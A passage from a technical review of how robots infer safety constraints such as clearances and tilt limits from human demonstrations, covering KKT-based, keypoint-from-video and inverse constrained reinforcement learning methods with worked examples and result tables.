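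The careless person's demonstration also shows why the proof of conservativeness fails for imperfect demonstrations. Solving the relaxed problem gives d = 0.34, which leaves no residual, instead of the true value of 0.30, which leaves a residual of 0.051. The true parameter is no longer in F, and the method labels a state at 0.32 m as guaranteed unsafe although it is safe. An engineer could accept every parameter with a residual below some threshold, but Chou and colleagues note that the relation between excess cost and KKT violation is generally unknown, so there is no obvious threshold. They report that the sets learned from imperfect demonstrations still tended to be conservative in practice.

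### The robot bartender

The paper's main test with human recordings used a model of a seven-jointed Kuka arm that serves drinks. The arm takes a drink from a cabinet or another bartender and delivers it to a customer at the counter. It must keep the drink level enough not to spill, keep its whole length clear of the furniture, and respect the customer's personal space. The personal-space rule keeps the arm out of a box-shaped region so that it doesn't come too close or make large sweeping movements from the sides or above, which a customer might find aggressive.

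A person gave five imperfect demonstrations in virtual reality. The assumed cost was the summed squared change in the joint angles. The method had to find 15 parameters:

| Part of the rule | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Edges of the bar top | 3 |
| Edges of the cabinet | 2 |
| Upper and lower limits on three tilt angles | 6 |
| Edges of the customer's personal space | 4 |

The team represented the body of the arm with 18 tracked points and required all of them to avoid the forbidden boxes. The relaxed problem took 17.2 seconds to solve on a laptop. Each later query about safe or unsafe states took 12 to 16 seconds on average.

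With all five demonstrations, the guaranteed safe and unsafe sets matched the true ones. The 2019 counterfactual method learned the tilt limits fairly well but did not learn that the bar top and cabinet were unsafe. The 18 points multiplied the size of its integer program, which limited how many counterfactuals it could use, and some of those counterfactuals were in fact safe because the person had not followed the optimal path.

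Chou and colleagues then extracted safe regions and gave them to an existing planner, CBiRRT, which produced new safe trajectories for the arm. The paper illustrates these trajectories but gives no success rate over many trials. The true rule in the experiment was known and made of boxes, as the method assumed. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a rule from imperfect human movement, but not that people's own sense of personal space is box-shaped.

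In another test, the arm moved a heavy object near some glassware, and the rule kept its hand outside an ellipse. Two demonstrations were enough to classify every state correctly. Queries averaged only 0.073 seconds, so the planner ran one whenever it needed to check a state. Two plans took 2 and 6 minutes. If queries took up all of the 2 minutes, the planner made about 1,600 of them. The same number would take about seven hours at the bartender task's 16 seconds per query, so extracting regions in advance is the only practical choice for the bartender task.

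A larger problem involved a simulated quadrotor carrying a delicate load. Its 23 parameters described two buildings and limits on the motor commands, tilt and rotation speeds. The method started with one box for the buildings, found no solution, and added a second. With six computer-generated demonstrations, it solved the problem in 19.4 seconds, even though it was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for the six weights in the cost function. The counterfactual method, which was given the exact cost function, did about as well on simple limits such as rotation speed but had trouble with the buildings and with unsafe sets in general.

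### A rule or a preference?

Stationarity depends on the gradient of the cost, so an error in the assumed gradient can change the inferred rule. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) measured this effect in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, using a method that also learns the dynamics. They replaced the true reward, which is the negative of a cost, with a neural network's estimate. In one of five simulated tasks, a network trained only to predict the reward's value led to an average of 133.5 violations per 1,000 steps. Training it to match the gradient as well reduced this to 51.1, and results also improved in the other four tasks.

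A missing term in the cost can remove the evidence for a rule altogether. Suppose the person also dislikes being close to the vase, which adds w/‖p‖² to the cost. At the recorded waypoint (0, 0.30), stationarity becomes:

4y − 2w/y³ − 2λy = 0, so λ = 2 − w/0.0081

If w = 0, then λ = 2, as before. If w = 0.0081, λ falls to 1 but is still positive, so d is still 0.30 m. If w = 0.0162, as for the earlier person who followed no rule, λ is zero and d can be anything from 0 to 0.30 m.

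Real recordings are not exact, so the explanation without a rule does not need w to be exactly 0.0162, which might seem an unlikely coincidence. With w = 0.016 and no rule, the best waypoint is at 0.299 m, a millimetre from the recorded one. No realistic recording of this one task could distinguish between the two explanations.

A second task can separate them. Chou and colleagues allow unknown weights in the cost, provided that they enter it linearly, and w does. With the goal at (1, 0.40), suppose the person again passes through (0, 0.30). Stationarity for this task gives:

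0.40 = 2w/0.027 + 0.60λ

Since λ cannot be negative, w is at most 0.0054. The multiplier for the first task must then be at least 1.33, so the rule was active and d = 0.30 m. If the person passes at about 0.37 m instead, as in the earlier example, only w = 0.0162 fits both tasks, and the recordings provide no evidence that a minimum clearance exists.

This works only if the assumed family of costs includes the person's real preference. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes the reward is known because many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same trajectories.

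A family with more unknown weights can work better than one with fewer. Chou and colleagues compared two families on the same demonstrations round a box. The first had two weights, for squared horizontal and vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The method learned nothing with it, and both guaranteed sets were empty. The second had 20 weights, on even powers of movement from the 2nd to the 20th, each between 0.001 and 5, and the method recovered the box exactly.

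Unlike positive weights, negative weights describe a person who wants a long path. Suppose the arm in the vase example can move at most 1.044 m per step. The path through (0, 0.30) is then also the longest one available, so a person who wanted a long path would take it even without a rule about the vase. Positive weights rule out this explanation, however many there are. If the cost is 2 + 2k‖p‖² for some unknown positive k, then λ = 2k is always positive and d is always 0.30 m.

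The weight k remains unknown because the multiplier adjusts to match it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that the same behaviour is consistent with more possible rewards when inequality constraints are active than when there are none. In its example, an agent has two actions and may choose one of them at most three-quarters of the time. Once the agent is at this limit, increasing the reward for that action does not change its best behaviour. A robot can still learn a clearance, but it cannot learn from the recordings how much effort the person would have made to keep it.

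### What local optimality leaves undecided

The KKT conditions describe only the immediate surroundings of a path. At (0, 0.30), they show that something prevents the cup from moving slightly closer to the vase. The value of d follows only because the rule is assumed to be a disc centred on the vase. If the rule could be any upright box, a box with no height just under the waypoint would also explain the recording, and the space between that box and the vase might then be safe.

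Chou and colleagues found this difference in a two-dimensional test with a box-shaped obstacle. They could prove part of the box unsafe when they assumed that the demonstrations were globally optimal. Assuming only local optimality, they could not prove any area safe or unsafe, because a horizontal line explained the same paths. In another case, explaining the demonstrations would have required two separate lines. The assumed form allowed only one box, which had to account for both lines, so the method recovered the box completely.

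They also prove that a method assuming local optimality can never learn more of the unsafe set than one assuming global optimality, provided that the global method has every lower-cost path. A globally optimal path also satisfies the KKT conditions, and the lower-cost paths then rule out further parameters. In practice, no sampler produces every lower-cost path, which is why the KKT method still learned more in the bartender and quadrotor tests.

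The KKT method needs equations for the robot's dynamics, whereas the 2019 method could work with a simulator alone. The number of unknowns in the KKT method also grows with each demonstration, so a few paths that touch the boundary from different sides are more useful than many that never touch it.

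## Learning clearances from video

The KKT method fits the numbers in a rule that someone has already written. Before it can find a clearance, an engineer must decide that the rule concerns the distance between the cup and the vase, not the cup's tilt or its distance from a sugar bowl. With video, the learner must also find the cup and the vase in each frame and measure the distance between them, because video contains only pixels, while joint readings give the arm's position directly.

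### Matching movements to a library

One solution is a library of *templates*, rules with blanks for the objects and the numbers. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah built one for C-LEARN in 2017. An operator steers the robot's hands through a 3D interface and marks the important poses, or *keyframes*. The operator demonstrates each type of grasp seven times, with the object in different places. C-LEARN groups similar keyframes and measures how much the hand's pose relative to the object varies within each group. If an angle hardly varies, C-LEARN selects a template that keeps an axis of the hand parallel or perpendicular to an axis of the object. If the position varies by more than a set amount, it selects a region that the hand may occupy. When an alignment holds at two keyframes in a row, it also requires the hand to move between them in a straight line.

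A new task then needs only one demonstration. C-LEARN compares its grasping keyframes with those in the library and copies the rules from the closest match. It takes the later steps from the demonstration and checks which templates still hold from one keyframe to the next. In 40 trials of four tasks, a two-armed robot succeeded 35 times on its own and all 40 times with a total of six corrections from an operator.

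C-LEARN has no template for a minimum distance, and its planner did not avoid collisions. Its selection test looks for low variation, so it would also miss a clearance. In the earlier recordings, the person passes the vase at 0.30, 0.34 and 0.45 m. These distances vary too much for the test to find a rule, although the person may never go below 0.30 m. If a person always passed at 0.45 m out of habit, the test would wrongly infer a rule.

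Li and Berenson used a similar test on a single demonstration. They treated an angle as limited if the demonstrator kept it within a range of 45°, and as free otherwise. If someone carried a screwdriver across a room without turning it, the robot would therefore learn that screwdrivers must not be turned.

*K-VIL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2022) brought this approach to video. Its five templates keep a point on one object at a fixed point, or on a fixed line, plane, curve or surface, relative to another object. For example, the spout of a kettle must end up above the rim of a cup. K-VIL again chooses templates by how much the points vary between demonstrations, and it needs more than ten demonstrations before it considers curves and surfaces. It has no template for keeping a minimum distance between objects.

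### From pixels to points in space

In October 2026, Qiu and colleagues published Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), a method for learning such distances. KCL chooses between candidate rules by checking which ones explain the demonstrator's detours, so it does not depend on low variation. It represents each object by a few *keypoints*, surface points that a computer can track through a video.

The recordings come from a depth camera, which measures a colour and a distance for every pixel. In the first frame, the image model SAM outlines each object. The outlined area is the object's *mask*, and the middle of the mask is its *centroid*. A second model, DINOv2, converts the appearance of each part of the image into a list of numbers. KCL groups the pixels in a mask by these numbers and picks the most typical pixel of each group as a keypoint. A mug might get one keypoint on the handle, one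 on the rim and one near the base, without anyone labelling them.

This procedure does not guarantee a keypoint on the part of the mug that would hit the vase first. If the handle sticks out 4 cm beyond the nearest keypoint, a clearance of 0.30 m for that keypoint lets the handle come within 0.26 m of the vase. This does no harm while the robot holds the mug as the demonstrator did, because the recorded distance includes the same offset. If the planner turns the mug, however, the handle may come closer to the vase than it did in the demonstration.

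KCL then follows the keypoints with *TAPNext++* (Jung, Zholus and colleagues, 2026), a tracker that also estimates whether each point is visible. Points that disappear and come back are harder to track. On a benchmark of robot videos, the tracker scored 61.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines position and visibility, but 52.4 on points that had just reappeared. On a benchmark with longer videos, it scored only 23.3 on reappearing points, though this was still the best score in the comparison. In *ReKep*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the tracker caused more of a keypoint-based robot's failures than any other component, because objects often blocked the camera's view. In the vase example, the arm could easily hide the cup at the closest approach, which is the moment that determines the clearance.

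Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps by deleting half the observations in a real recording of a wheeled robot and interpolating them. The learned clearances changed by at most 9.3 mm. Hiding a continuous stretch of a pouring video changed them by at most 0.4 mm. A gap over the closest approach could cause a larger error. If the cup's clearance dips from 0.34 to 0.30 m and back while the cup is out of view, interpolation gives a steady 0.34 m, and the learned clearance is 4 cm too large.

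The last step is to lift the points into 3D. For a pixel u columns from the centre of the image, the sideways position is:

X = Z · u / f

Here Z is the measured depth and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a depth of 1 m and a focal length of 600 pixels, a tracking error of 6 pixels becomes a 1 cm error. If the tracked point slips off the edge of the cup onto the wall behind it, the depth is wrong as well, and the error can be far larger.

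KCL lifts the centroids in a similar way, which can misplace them because a camera captures only one side of an object. Suppose the vase is centred at the origin with a radius of 0.06 m, and its centroid lands on the side facing the camera, at (0, 0.06). A cup that passes at (0, 0.30) is then 0.24 m from the centroid, although it is 0.30 m from the middle of the vase. If the planner later sends a cup round the far side at the same distance from the centroid, the cup passes at (0, −0.18), only 0.18 m from the middle.

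### Fitting many candidate rules at once

The KKT conditions require equations of motion, and a rope has no convenient ones. KCL therefore trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next positions:

P(t+1) = P(t) + α ⊙ (change due to the command) + (change without a command)

P lists the coordinates of all the keypoints and centroids, and α scales the command's effect on each coordinate (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). Videos of people contain no motor commands, so the team used the velocity of the movement as the command.

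The two main templates are a distance rule and a tilt rule:

ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0

σ − cos²(angle) ≤ 0

In the first, p is a keypoint, c is a centroid, and ρ is the square of the clearance. In the second, the angle is between a line through two keypoints and a fixed axis, such as the vertical. A limit of 30° corresponds to σ = 0.75. Because the cosine is squared, an upside-down cup also satisfies the tilt rule. A planner that checks closely spaced states should not turn an upright cup upside down, since the cup would have to pass through the horizontal, where the cosine is zero and the rule is broken. For the pouring videos, the team avoided the problem by measuring the angle from the cup's starting orientation.

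The number of possible rules grows quickly. Eight keypoints and four masks give 32 keypoint-centroid distances, and the 28 pairs of keypoints give 84 tilt rules across three axes. KCL fits all their thresholds together in one relaxed KKT problem. This is practical because solving took about 2 seconds or less on average, even with 50 keypoints and 50 centroids.

Many of the fitted rules are unnecessary. Suppose a lamp stands at the other end of the table and the cup never comes within 0.80 m of it. A clearance of 0.80 m from the lamp fits the recording perfectly, but it would keep later plans away from the lamp for no reason. To remove such rules, KCL first drops every rule that never reaches its limit in the recordings. It then loosens each remaining rule slightly and solves the problem again. If ρ for the vase falls from 0.09 to 0.08, the rule no longer touches the recorded waypoint at (0,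 0.30). Its multiplier must then be zero, which leaves a cost gradient of 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 unexplained, so KCL keeps the rule. Loosening the lamp rule leaves nothing new unexplained, so KCL discards it. The planner may then go close to the lamp, even though the demonstrator never showed that this was safe.

This test can fail when objects stand in line. If a sugar bowl stands behind the vase, at (0, −0.20), the waypoint is 0.30 m from the vase and 0.50 m from the bowl, and either distance rule explains the detour. Loosening one rule leaves the other in force, so both appear unnecessary. An engineer should therefore remove such candidate rules one at a time and solve again after each removal. Even then, the choice between vase and bowl is arbitrary, and if only the bowl's rule survives, the vase is unprotected once the bowl is taken away. A second recording with the bowl elsewhere would settle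 the question, because only the vase's rule would still explain the detour.

Some tasks need different rules at different times. When someone pours from a cup, the cup must stay upright on the way to the container but can tilt once it is above it. KCL can give the solver extra yes-or-no variables that assign each frame to a stage, so that the solver finds the stage boundaries and the thresholds together. In a simulated knot-tying task, it placed the boundaries at steps 18 and 48. It also found that the rope's end stayed within 4.2 cm of the loop in the second stage and within 11.1 cm of its final position in the third. These values were close to the true ones. Given three possible sequences of stages, the solver chose the right one, but the unexplained remainder was less than 1% smaller than for the runner-up, so a little noise could reverse such a choice.

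### Results on the car, arm and rope

Qiu and colleagues compared KCL with K-VIL, ReKep and MBIRL on the same demonstrations and keypoint tracks. In ReKep, a vision-language model writes the constraints as short programs. MBIRL is the soft-objective method mentioned earlier, from *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020).

The tests simulated a car and a cup-carrying arm for 1,000 trials each, and a rope for 100. The team did not run K-VIL on the rope because K-VIL has no templates for objects that bend. The "learned clearance" column gives the share of trials that satisfied the rules inferred from the demonstrations.

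| Task | Method | Kept learned clearance | Avoided obstacle | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | KCL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car | K-VIL | 18.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Car | ReKep | 0% | 60.8% | 100% |
| Car | MBIRL | 0% | 7.0% | 100% |
| Arm | KCL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm | K-VIL | 63.5% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Arm | ReKep | 64.9% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Arm | MBIRL | 0.3% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Rope | KCL | 95% | 92% | 100% |
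| Rope | ReKep | 19% | 24% | 100% |
| Rope | MBIRL | 38% | 82% | 0% |

One safety column checks whether a plan hits the obstacle, and the other checks whether it keeps the learned clearance. In the car task, K-VIL's plans almost never hit the obstacle, but at least 81% of them missed it by less than the learned clearance. The clearance check favours KCL by design, because KCL's planner enforces the clearance and the other planners never receive it. The obstacle check is the fairer comparison, and on it KCL beat K-VIL by 0.3 percentage points for the car and 2.9 for the arm. The learned clearance still matters if the demonstrator had a reason for it, such as a vase that wobbles when something brushes past.

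MBIRL's low scores may come partly from the form of its cost function. In Das and colleagues' original version, every term measures a keypoint's distance from its goal position, and none involves obstacles. If the comparison kept that form, MBIRL could not directly represent a reason to avoid an obstacle.

KCL's own rope result was imperfect. Since 95 plans kept the learned clearance and only 92 avoided the obstacle, at least three plans kept the clearance and still failed the obstacle check. Qiu and colleagues do not explain these failures. One possible cause is that the rules apply only to tracked points, and the rope between two points can sag or swing into the obstacle. Another is the error in the clearance itself:

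| Task | Clearance error, simulation | Clearance error, hardware | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.1 cm | 2.1 cm | 5 |
| Arm | 3.0 cm | 4.5 cm | 5 |
| Rope | 3.2 cm | 2.9 cm | 6 |
| Pouring | – | 2.0 cm | 5 |
| Hammer | – | 0.4 cm | 5 |

All 26 hardware trials succeeded, but five successes on one task are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The large simulated tests do not make up for the small number of hardware trials, because the simulator supplied the masks and initial keypoints, which on real hardware come from SAM and DINOv2.

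Knowing the demonstrator's exact cost made little difference to the car results. The clearance error was 1.1 cm with the exact cost and 1.2 cm when the solver had to find the weights of three possible costs. Even with exact equations of motion, KCL estimated a clearance of 0.572 m instead of the true 0.588 m in a separate car test that used keypoints taken from rendered images.

### From noisy points to a safety margin

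Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of tracking errors by adding random noise to the car's keypoints. Each row summarises ten trials:

| Noise per coordinate (m) | Typical clearance error (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 0.10 | 0.122 |
| 0.15 | 0.170 |
| 0.20 | 0.191 |

The error in the table is zero without noise, but the simulated car task had a clearance error of 1.1 cm, so the table appears to show only the error that noise adds. The noise never changed which rules were active.

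At low noise levels, the clearance error is larger than the noise itself. One likely reason is that the smallest distance reading sets the clearance, as in the earlier example of a camera error. Suppose a cup stays 0.30 m from the vase for 20 frames, and each distance reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The smallest of the 20 readings will average about 0.281 m. With 200 frames, it will average about 0.273 m. More video of the same movement therefore pushes the estimated clearance further below the true distance, which makes it less safe.

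The planner can compensate by enlarging the clearance. If each keypoint is off by at most εₖ and each centroid by at most ε_c, a measured distance is off by at most r = εₖ + ε_c. For a single distance rule, Qiu and colleagues prove that the error in ρ is at most:

2·d·r + r² + κ·ε_f·ν

Here d is the measured distance that sets the rule. The last term covers errors in the learned dynamics. In it, ε_f is the error in the network's derivatives, ν limits the size of the dynamics multipliers, and κ measures how strongly ρ reacts. For the vase, with a 5 mm error in each point, r is 0.01 m and the first two terms add up to 0.0061. Adding this to 0.09 gives 0.0961, which is 0.31². The planner should therefore keep 0.31 m away, before any allowance for errors in the dynamics.

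When the team did the same calculation for the rope, disturbing the points by up to 5 mm changed the learned clearance from 0.3816 to 0.3803 m. The perception terms add 0.00771 to ρ and the dynamics term adds 0.00200, which raises the clearance to 0.3928 m. But the team could not measure the three constants in the dynamics term, so they chose illustrative values. If the product of those constants were ten times larger, the clearance would have to be about 0.415 m.

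The resulting increase of 1.25 cm is smaller than the 3.2 cm clearance error in the simulated rope task, so it would not have covered that error if the estimated clearance was too small. The team did not report whether the estimate was too small or too large, and the rope was safe anyway if it was too large. The proof also requires a firm limit on the error of every point in every frame, and a tracker that jumps from the cup to the background breaks that limit.

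KCL adds a further margin because the network's small prediction errors accumulate as the robot executes the plan, so the keypoints drift from their planned positions. It estimates the size of these errors from recordings not used for training. It then uses *system level synthesis* to calculate how far such errors can push the robot while its controller corrects them. This gives a tube around the planned path with a radius rₜ at each step t. In the rope example, the planned distance must be at least 0.3928 m + rₜ. For the vase, a tube radius of 2 cm would raise the required distance from 0.31 to 0.33 m.

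### When the true rule is not in the library

All these margins depend on the rule having the right form. Suppose a person passes the vase at 0.30 m when moving at 0.5 m/s, and at 0.40 m when moving at 1 m/s. KCL's distance template does not include speed, so the closest pass again sets the clearance, at 0.30 m. A plan moving at 1 m/s could then pass 10 cm closer to the vase than the person did at that speed.

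The fast recording does provide a warning. The rule is inactive at 0.40 m, so a cost gradient of 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 remains unexplained. The template d = a + b × speed, with a = 0.20 m and b = 0.20 s, would explain it. But two parameters can always be fitted to two recordings, so only a third recording at another speed could test the new template. A larger library can also hide the warning, because an unrelated rule may happen to reach its limit at the same waypoint and seem to explain the detour.

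If the shape is the only thing wrong, the designer can add more flexible shapes. In one test, the unsafe set consisted of two circular obstacles, and Qiu and colleagues gave KCL a peanut-shaped template with three parameters. From one demonstration, KCL learned an approximation with a false-positive rate of 1.11% and a false-negative rate of 0.20%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that several circular distance rules could also approximate a peanut-shaped obstacle. As with Chou and colleagues' boxes, the designer cannot prove from the recordings that there are enough shapes.

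Zhang and colleagues replaced the templates with a neural network that can represent almost any shape. They tested it on four simulated mazes and measured overlap, the area shared by the true and learned unsafe regions divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the next-best method. When measuring each method's overlap, however, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe. The overlap therefore shows how well the network found the obstacles' positions and shapes, but not whether it could on its own determine how far the unsafe region extends, which is what a clearance specifies.

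Plans based on the network's maps still entered the true unsafe region at 4.2% to 9.3% of time steps, depending on the maze. The learned map accounts for only part of these violations, because the simulated vehicle cut corners and entered the region at up to 6.0% of time steps even when the same planner used the true map. The designer also still has to choose the network's input features. If they do not include how full a glass is, the network cannot learn to give a full glass more room than an empty one.

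## Inferring constraints when the dynamics are unknown

The KKT conditions include derivatives of the robot's motion, which have to come from equations or from a trained network. For many robots, only a simulator is available. It computes the next state, but foot contacts and collisions often leave it without usable derivatives. *Reinforcement learning* still works because it finds good behaviour by trial and error, and several research groups have adapted it to infer constraints.

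### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* describes a task by its states x, its actions u, the probability of each next state, and a reward r(x, u). The next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a function c(x, u) that scores violations, and a budget α:

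maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(x(t), u(t))]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(x(t), u(t))] ≤ α

E is the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count less. Papers in this field call c a cost, but *violation score* avoids confusion with the path cost J.

Suppose c is 1 at every time step when the cup is too close to the vase, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, a budget of 0.05 permits a policy that puts the cup too close for one step in every twentieth run. Protecting the vase requires a budget of 0, which makes the constraint hard.

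*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) recovers c from demonstrations. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write that ICRL methods usually simplify the problem by assuming the reward is known and inferring only the constraints.

### Scoring a constraint by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry assume that people usually choose high-reward paths, but not always the best one. For a path ξ that obeys the constraints C, their model gives the probability

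P(ξ | C) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Z(C)

Any other path has probability zero. R(ξ) is the path's total reward, and β measures how consistently the person picks high-reward paths. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β·R) over all permitted paths, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a *maximum-entropy* model because it is the most random distribution with a given average reward.

Adding a constraint removes paths from Z(C), which raises the probability of every remaining path. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

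In the vase example, suppose the cup can take only four paths, the person chose (0, 0.30), and β is 10. Each path has weight exp(−10(J − 2)), since a shared factor cancels out.

| Waypoint | Cost J | Weight | No rule | 0.10 forbidden | 0.10 and 0.20 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.10) | 2.02 | 0.819 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 0.20) | 2.08 | 0.449 | 30% | 69% | 0% |
| (0, 0.30) | 2.18 | 0.165 | 11% | 25% | 80% |
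| (0, 0.40) | 2.32 | 0.041 | 3% | 6% | 20% |

Forbidding the two closest paths raises the probability of the demonstration from 11% to 80%. Also forbidding the path (0, 0.40) raises it to 100%, although that path is farther from the vase than the demonstrated one. If the learner may forbid any set of states, forbidding every state that does not appear in a demonstration always gives the highest likelihood.

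A rule of fixed form prevents this mistake, because a disc around the vase that covers 0.40 m must also cover 0.30 m. But the likelihood is still highest at the largest clearance that the recordings allow. If the start and goal are both at a height of 0.40 m, the person goes straight through (0, 0.40). This path has a probability of 41% without a rule and 100% with a clearance of 0.40 m. The KKT conditions give no lower limit on the clearance, since the person makes no detour.

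Scobee and Sastry control the problem by adding constraints one at a time. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. Each round adds the candidate that rules out the paths with the highest total predicted probability, and the algorithm stops when the fit improves by less than a threshold. The measure of fit is the *KL divergence* between the predicted and recorded paths, which for one recording is −ln of its predicted probability. In the example, the divergence falls from 2.19 to 1.38, 0.22 and finally 0.

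The last step improves the fit by 0.22. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests, so their algorithm would wrongly forbid (0, 0.40). With a more consistent demonstrator (β = 20), the last step would improve the fit by only 0.06, and the algorithm would stop before forbidding (0, 0.40). More recordings would also help, because at β = 10 the person takes the 0.40 m path about one time in five, and a single recording of that path prevents the algorithm from forbidding it.

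The tests had similar errors. On a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a forbidden diagonal move that demonstrators had no reason to make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, many of the constraints it added were false. Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They learned the reward from people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, and also marked three squares outside it.

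The calculation needs a finite list of states and the transition probabilities between them. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends it to continuous systems by dividing their state spaces into cells, and tests this on a pendulum. The path probabilities are exact only if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) handles random outcomes with causal entropy, which scores each action using only what the demonstrator could have known at that moment.

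### From a list of states to a neural network

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network ζ(x, u). Its output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. The score of a whole path, ζ(ξ), is the product of the scores of its steps. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy in the simulator to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding pairs with low scores.
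2. Run the policy to collect sample paths.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of the demonstrations and lower those of the sample paths.

The third step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood:

(average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(ξ) over sample paths)

In the vase example, the first policy sends the cup through (0, 0), so the network lowers the score there. The next policy passes a little farther out, and the network does the same there. Once the policy passes about 0.30 m away, as the demonstrator does, the two averages cancel and learning stops. An extra term pulls all the scores towards 1 to keep the forbidden region as small as possible.

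Anwar and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant" with 113 state dimensions. Both robots move more easily backwards than forwards, and the hidden rule forbade positions behind −3. The trained robots earned about as much reward as the demonstrator, and so did those trained with an adapted imitation method. The team then gave the ant's constraint to two other robots, a point-shaped one and an ant with two disabled legs. These reached the demonstrator's performance only with the ICRL constraint. With the constraints from the imitation method and from a simple classifier, they never broke the rule but earned less than robots that ignored it, apparently because those constraints forbade far too much.

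The policy breaks the true rule many times during training, because it has to try a shortcut before the network can forbid it. These violations are harmless in a simulator but would break vases on a real table.

### One constraint for several tasks

Kim and colleagues describe the same alternation as a game between two optimisers. One chooses a policy π with a high reward. The other chooses the constraint c that most clearly separates these policies from the demonstrator's policy π_E. Writing J(π, r) for the expected total of r under policy π, the game is:

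max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The multiplier λ again sets the constraint's weight. After enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and, on average, commits at most slightly more violations than the demonstrator. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the demonstrator is safe, though not necessarily optimal.

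The guarantee covers the policy's behaviour, not the constraint itself. If two constraints differ only where the demonstrator never goes, it may be impossible to tell them apart from the recordings. A learned constraint can also include states from which a violation is unavoidable, which matters later for the region a robot can stay in.

With only one task, the game often produces an overly strict constraint like the one described earlier. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add randomness to the policy to make it explore, and a random policy eventually visits every reachable state. The constraint optimiser can then separate the policy from the demonstrator by forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit, as the likelihood did with (0, 0.40).

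Kim and colleagues therefore train one policy per task and require all of them to obey the same constraint. If a second task moves the goal to (1, 0.80), the most efficient waypoint becomes (0, 0.40), and the person goes through it. The shared constraint can then no longer forbid that point.

One test of this used a simulated ant robot in a maze with ten goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A network trained on one goal learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed, whereas one network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

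Complete recovery would take much more data. Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a table with 100 cells and four moves. They also prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the learned constraint gives nearly the demonstrator's safety and reward on average over new tasks. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of tasks the bound requires.

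One task was enough when the constraint was assumed to have a simple form. The learned limits on the ant's speed and position were within 0.006 of the true values, compared with errors of 0.246 and 0.311 for a version of Chou and colleagues' method, which uses known dynamics to sample paths that score better than the demonstrations on the task objective. This comparison is weak evidence against the original method because Kim and colleagues replaced both its sampler and its integer program to make it run on these tasks.

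### SafeQIL: learning safe behaviour without a rule

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* that scoring a whole path by multiplying its step scores is too strict. If nine steps score 1 and one scores 0.1, the product is 0.1 and the whole path looks unsafe. The robot then gains little by returning to safety after a doubtful step.

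Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores individual steps by learning a *Q-value* for each state and action, the total reward the robot can expect from that point on. A second network estimates the probability φ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. The robot receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty of log φ in unfamiliar ones. This penalty is −0.1 at φ = 0.9 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01.

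SafeQIL also limits Q-values in unfamiliar states. If a shortcut close to the vase has a Q-value of 10 and the nearest demonstrated state has a value of 8, training pushes the shortcut's value down towards 8. The robot is then less likely to take an untested shortcut just because its predicted reward is high.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four simulated driving and pushing tasks. They compared SafeQIL with ICRL, with a version of ICRL that estimates a range of possible constraints (VICRL), and with an imitation method (SAC-GAIL). Each cell gives the average violation score per run, followed by the reward.

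| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 44.8 / 7.2 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Circle | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 34.0 / 11.9 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 98.2 / 0.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 0 / 14.1 |
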